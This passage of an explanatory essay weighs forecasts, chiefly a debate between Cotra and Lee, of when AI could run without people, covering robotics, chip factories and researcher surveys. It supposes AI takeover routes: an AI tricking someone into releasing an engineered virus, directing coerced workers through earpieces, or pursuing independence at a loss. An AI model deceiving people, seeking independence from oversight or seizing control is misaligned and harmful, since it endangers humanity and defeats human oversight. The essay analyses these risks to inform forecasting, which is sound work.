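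Killing everyone would be hard. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that the collapse of civilization would not by itself cause extinction, because people live all over the world and some depend little on modern infrastructure. Something else would have to kill every survivor, perhaps an engineered virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that making one would be easy. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he points out that a single step at the wrong temperature or in the wrong order can ruin the work. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that an AI could trick a person into building and releasing the virus, though the AI would then still be relying on people.

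### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee use the same definition of self-sufficient AI but arrive at dates decades apart. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics for Understanding AI, puts the chance of it arriving within twenty years at less than 10%. His median is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. By comparison, a 50% chance within ten years would mean a 75% chance within twenty, if the chance were the same every year.

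Cotra and Lee disagree less about how clever AI will become. According to Cotra, Lee wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. He doubts it would have enough robot bodies.

As Cotra understands it, companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but these robots aren't very useful yet. She suspects that their brains hold them back more than their bodies do. Lee points to the human hand, which is full of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. According to the moderator Clara Collier's summary, the roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that robots don't even have the sensors to collect training data for this kind of skill. Different sensors might work, much as self-driving cars supplement their cameras with lidar and radar. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with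 bad hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people had redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. The difficulty of building good hands therefore seems more likely to delay robots than to stop them permanently.

Durability is a harder problem. A human body can work for decades, while Lee imagines a prototype robot that costs a million dollars and needs repair after a few days. Suppose a robot works w hours between breakdowns, and each repair takes r hours of robot labor, including the work of making the parts. Repairs then take up a share r/w of the robots' working hours. If w is 1,000 and r is 50, the share is 5%. If w is only 40 and r is still 50, the robots need 50 hours of repair work for every 40 hours they can work, so they cannot do all their own repairs. Such robots might still be useful in a factory with human mechanics, but without people they would all eventually stop.

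Lee expects that going from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion cost-effective robots will take 10 to 20 years. If factories made 10,000 robots in the first year and doubled their output every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years and 100 million after a little over thirteen. If output tripled every year, they would reach 100 million in about nine. For Cotra's forecast to hold, output would therefore have to more than double each year, or the AI population would have to manage with perhaps ten million robots. Lee agrees that such growth is fairly predictable once it has started, but thinks nobody can tell when robots will be good enough to start it. He says that Waymo's driving software already handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that it proved very hard to predict how long the rest would take.

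### Chip factories and the last 1%

Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know details like which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that future AI may be good enough at learning by trial and error to work out the rest.

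Her first answer is convincing for an AI that can wait. In Lee's example the workers disappear overnight, but such an AI could work beside them for years before doing without them. His example is a stronger objection when the AI is in a hurry, as Sable is.

Whether companies would automate everything depends on what they would gain. Lee asks whether a chip factory would run much faster without its workers. If it wouldn't, the owner would save little more than their wages. Cotra replies that the main gain would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can easily supply, and Collier adds that the United States lacks trained people to staff new plants. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but suspects that the shortage is of expertise that is hard to write down, and that robots wouldn't supply it.

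Companies have less incentive to automate fully outside the chip factories. Lee expects them to automate 95 to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, because a robot bolted to the floor is cheaper than a humanoid, even after paying someone to carry parts to it. A company has no reason to replace that person until a machine costs less than the wage, but self-sufficiency requires machines that can do every essential step. If the supply chain had 1,000 such steps, and each had an independent 99% chance of running without people, the chance that all of them would is about 0.004%.

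The steps probably aren't independent, though. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn mining, construction and maintenance together, just as language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions from the same broad training. If she is right, the last 1% could disappear from many industries at about the same time. If robots stay specialized, some essential step will probably need a person for a long time. An AI that already controlled companies might also automate the last steps at a loss, because it would value independence more than profit.

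Cotra thinks AI might bypass humanoid robots. A superintelligence in a data center could direct people and robots in laboratory research until they produced tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks such machines might take decades to develop. Here they disagree about how quickly a mind far above the human level could invent radically new technology, which is hard to predict from trends in robot production.

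### Workers with earpieces

A much weaker milestone would be enough for an AI willing to keep some people. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do with their hands, so they need no special knowledge. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

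Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people AI would need to do the work that millions of robots couldn't. Cotra finds it plausible that a few thousand would be enough. Lee is unsure but thinks it would take tens of millions, because that work is spread around the world. If the AI needs a resource from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do what the machines can't, and other people have to climb telephone poles and move through crawl spaces to connect cables. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people.

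Either number is too small to protect most people, since even 50 million workers are only about 0.6% of the world's 8.3 billion people. The number matters more for whether an AI could take over. Cotra worries that once an AI needs only a few thousand workers, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could make a takeover possible. Tens of millions of workers on several continents would be harder to control, and the AI could hardly hide its dependence on them.

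### When people get in the way

Self-sufficient AI might still do much better with people than without them. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra therefore distinguishes three milestones by what would happen to an industry's output if people stopped working in it. H is what people produce without the AI or machines. As in the first section, S is what the AI produces alone, T is what people and the AI produce together, and c is the cost of keeping people.

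| Milestone | Effect of removing people | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Output falls, but not to zero | S > 0 |
| Parity | Output falls less than it would if the AI were removed | S > H |
| Supremacy | Output rises, once the cost of people is counted | S > T − c |

Farming has not reached even the first milestone. Cotra thinks yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, but would fall to zero without people because the machines would sit idle.

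She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, though she wouldn't be shocked if it already had. Her best guess is that large teams of agents left alone at an AI company would get stuck within weeks. Companies are unlikely to test this, since none would hand its research to agents that could only just manage it. She thinks parity might follow a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year.

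The last milestone Cotra describes is supremacy in AI production, which covers everything needed to make and run AI, including chips and power stations. At that point, she writes, people would be "worse than useless" for achieving any physical result that an outside observer could check, such as mining ore or launching something into space. Like a chess player working with an engine, a person could do no better than agree with the AI every time. She thinks AI systems could then easily take over the world if they wanted to, because every country would depend on an automated military.

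An AI that had reached self-sufficiency but not production supremacy could survive without people but might still gain by keeping them. How long this stage would last is uncertain. Cotra treats the step from superhuman research to production supremacy as mainly a matter of installing AI in enough places and building enough robots. Lee expects that work to take decades.

### What AI researchers expect

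Interviews and surveys of AI researchers mostly cover related questions. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

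Both groups have reasons to lean the way they do. Company researchers have seen rapid progress up close, but their employers need to impress investors. One doctoral student said that academics who raise the subject risk being taken for crackpots. The interviewees also disagreed about what companies would do with people. A professor expected companies to "try to remove the humans, by all means" once people became the bottleneck. A researcher at a leading company thought AI developers would have good reason to trade with the rest of the economy, because they know so little about other fields.

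Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25. They recruited ten of the 25 through acquaintances and recommendations. They found most of the others through papers and workshops on related subjects, so the sample favors people who had already thought about these questions. The interviews are also about research and contain little about whether AI could run mines and power stations.

AI Impacts ran the newest large survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,052 replied, a response rate of 10%, compared with the 15% AI Impacts reported for its 2023 survey. The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species",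 in the wording given by *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%.

That wording combines two outcomes that are distinct in this dispute. Someone who thinks AI will kill everyone and someone who thinks people will survive without any power could give the same answer. The figures therefore don't show how many researchers expect AI to do without people.

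Another pair of questions from AI Impacts was more relevant to self-sufficiency. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. But they didn't give a 50% chance that it would be possible to automate every occupation until 2098. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close. They are 56 years apart, which is more than the gap between Cotra and Lee.

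A low response rate distorts a survey only if the people who reply differ from those who don't, but they can differ a lot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that a Harvard audience gave a median answer of about 50% to a slightly altered version of the extinction question, ten times the median among the researchers surveyed in 2023. Katja Grace defends AI Impacts' methods in its *FAQ*, noting that another large survey of AI researchers had a response rate of only 4%. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

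L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI with human values at Anthropic, estimated in September 2026 that the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years was above 10%. This is hard to reconcile with Lee's forecast, which puts the chance that AI becomes self-sufficient below 10% even within twenty years. If an AI that wants to survive must become self-sufficient before it kills everyone, the chance that such an AI causes extinction within ten years must also be below 10%. Somebody who agreed with Lee could reach Hubinger's figure only by counting extinction from accidents, human misuse or systems indifferent to their own survival. Lee's forecast does not limit the chance that people lose power in the same way, because that could happen before AI is self-sufficient.

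Agreement on a number is also weak evidence when the answers have a common source. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting the survey question to 241 language models. Their answers probably reflect published polls, so they shouldn't count as additional opinions.

### What they disagree about

More information helps more when experts disagree about how the world works than when they want different things. In *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the arguments about AI risk from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises on which each pair of arguments conflicted. Of the basic disagreements, 40.1% concerned causes, 25.7% forecasts and only 11.1%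 values. Pessimists mostly described AI as having goals and abilities that emerge beyond its makers' control, while optimists described it as something people design.

Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and language models also judged which premises conflicted. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but that doesn't show that the models classified the disagreements correctly. The result still fits the debate between Cotra and Lee, who disagree about robots and factories but show no sign of disagreeing about whether extinction would be bad.

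### The record of AI forecasts

Portfolio reports that in 2016 researchers gave even odds that machines would outdo people at every task by 2061, 45 years away. By the end of 2024, that date had moved up to 2042, 18 years away. Such a large revision suggests that the earlier group relied heavily on guesswork, and the later group may have done so too. The later group also answered before the agent incidents and the acceleration of AI research in 2026.

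Forecasts about physical machines have often been too early. Six years before the debate, Lee wrote that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. The company he visited has grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere, and he cannot say exactly why. This is partly why he is cautious about humanoids. Forecasts about software can also be too early, as the first chapters of *AI 2027* were. The date when AI becomes self-sufficient depends on both software and machines, so neither Cotra's confidence in rapid AI progress nor Lee's experience with robots is enough to predict it.

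Surveys and interviews are therefore useful evidence that many informed people take the danger seriously, but poor evidence for any particular date or percentage. In Scripps News, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects more basically to predictions of extinction because scientific claims must be open to disproof. Nobody can test a 10% chance of extinction by waiting to see whether it happens, but people can test predictions about some of the steps that would have to come first.

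Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch over the next two or three years: the number of humanoid robots, what they can do, and how much they cost to buy and repair. Lee would decide he was wrong if the number of humanoids grew rapidly, even if they were mediocre. Cotra would forecast a later date for the route through robots if general-purpose robotics stagnated. She also wants somebody to map the whole AI supply chain, count how many people it could lose today without harm to the AI, and repeat the count as automation spreads.
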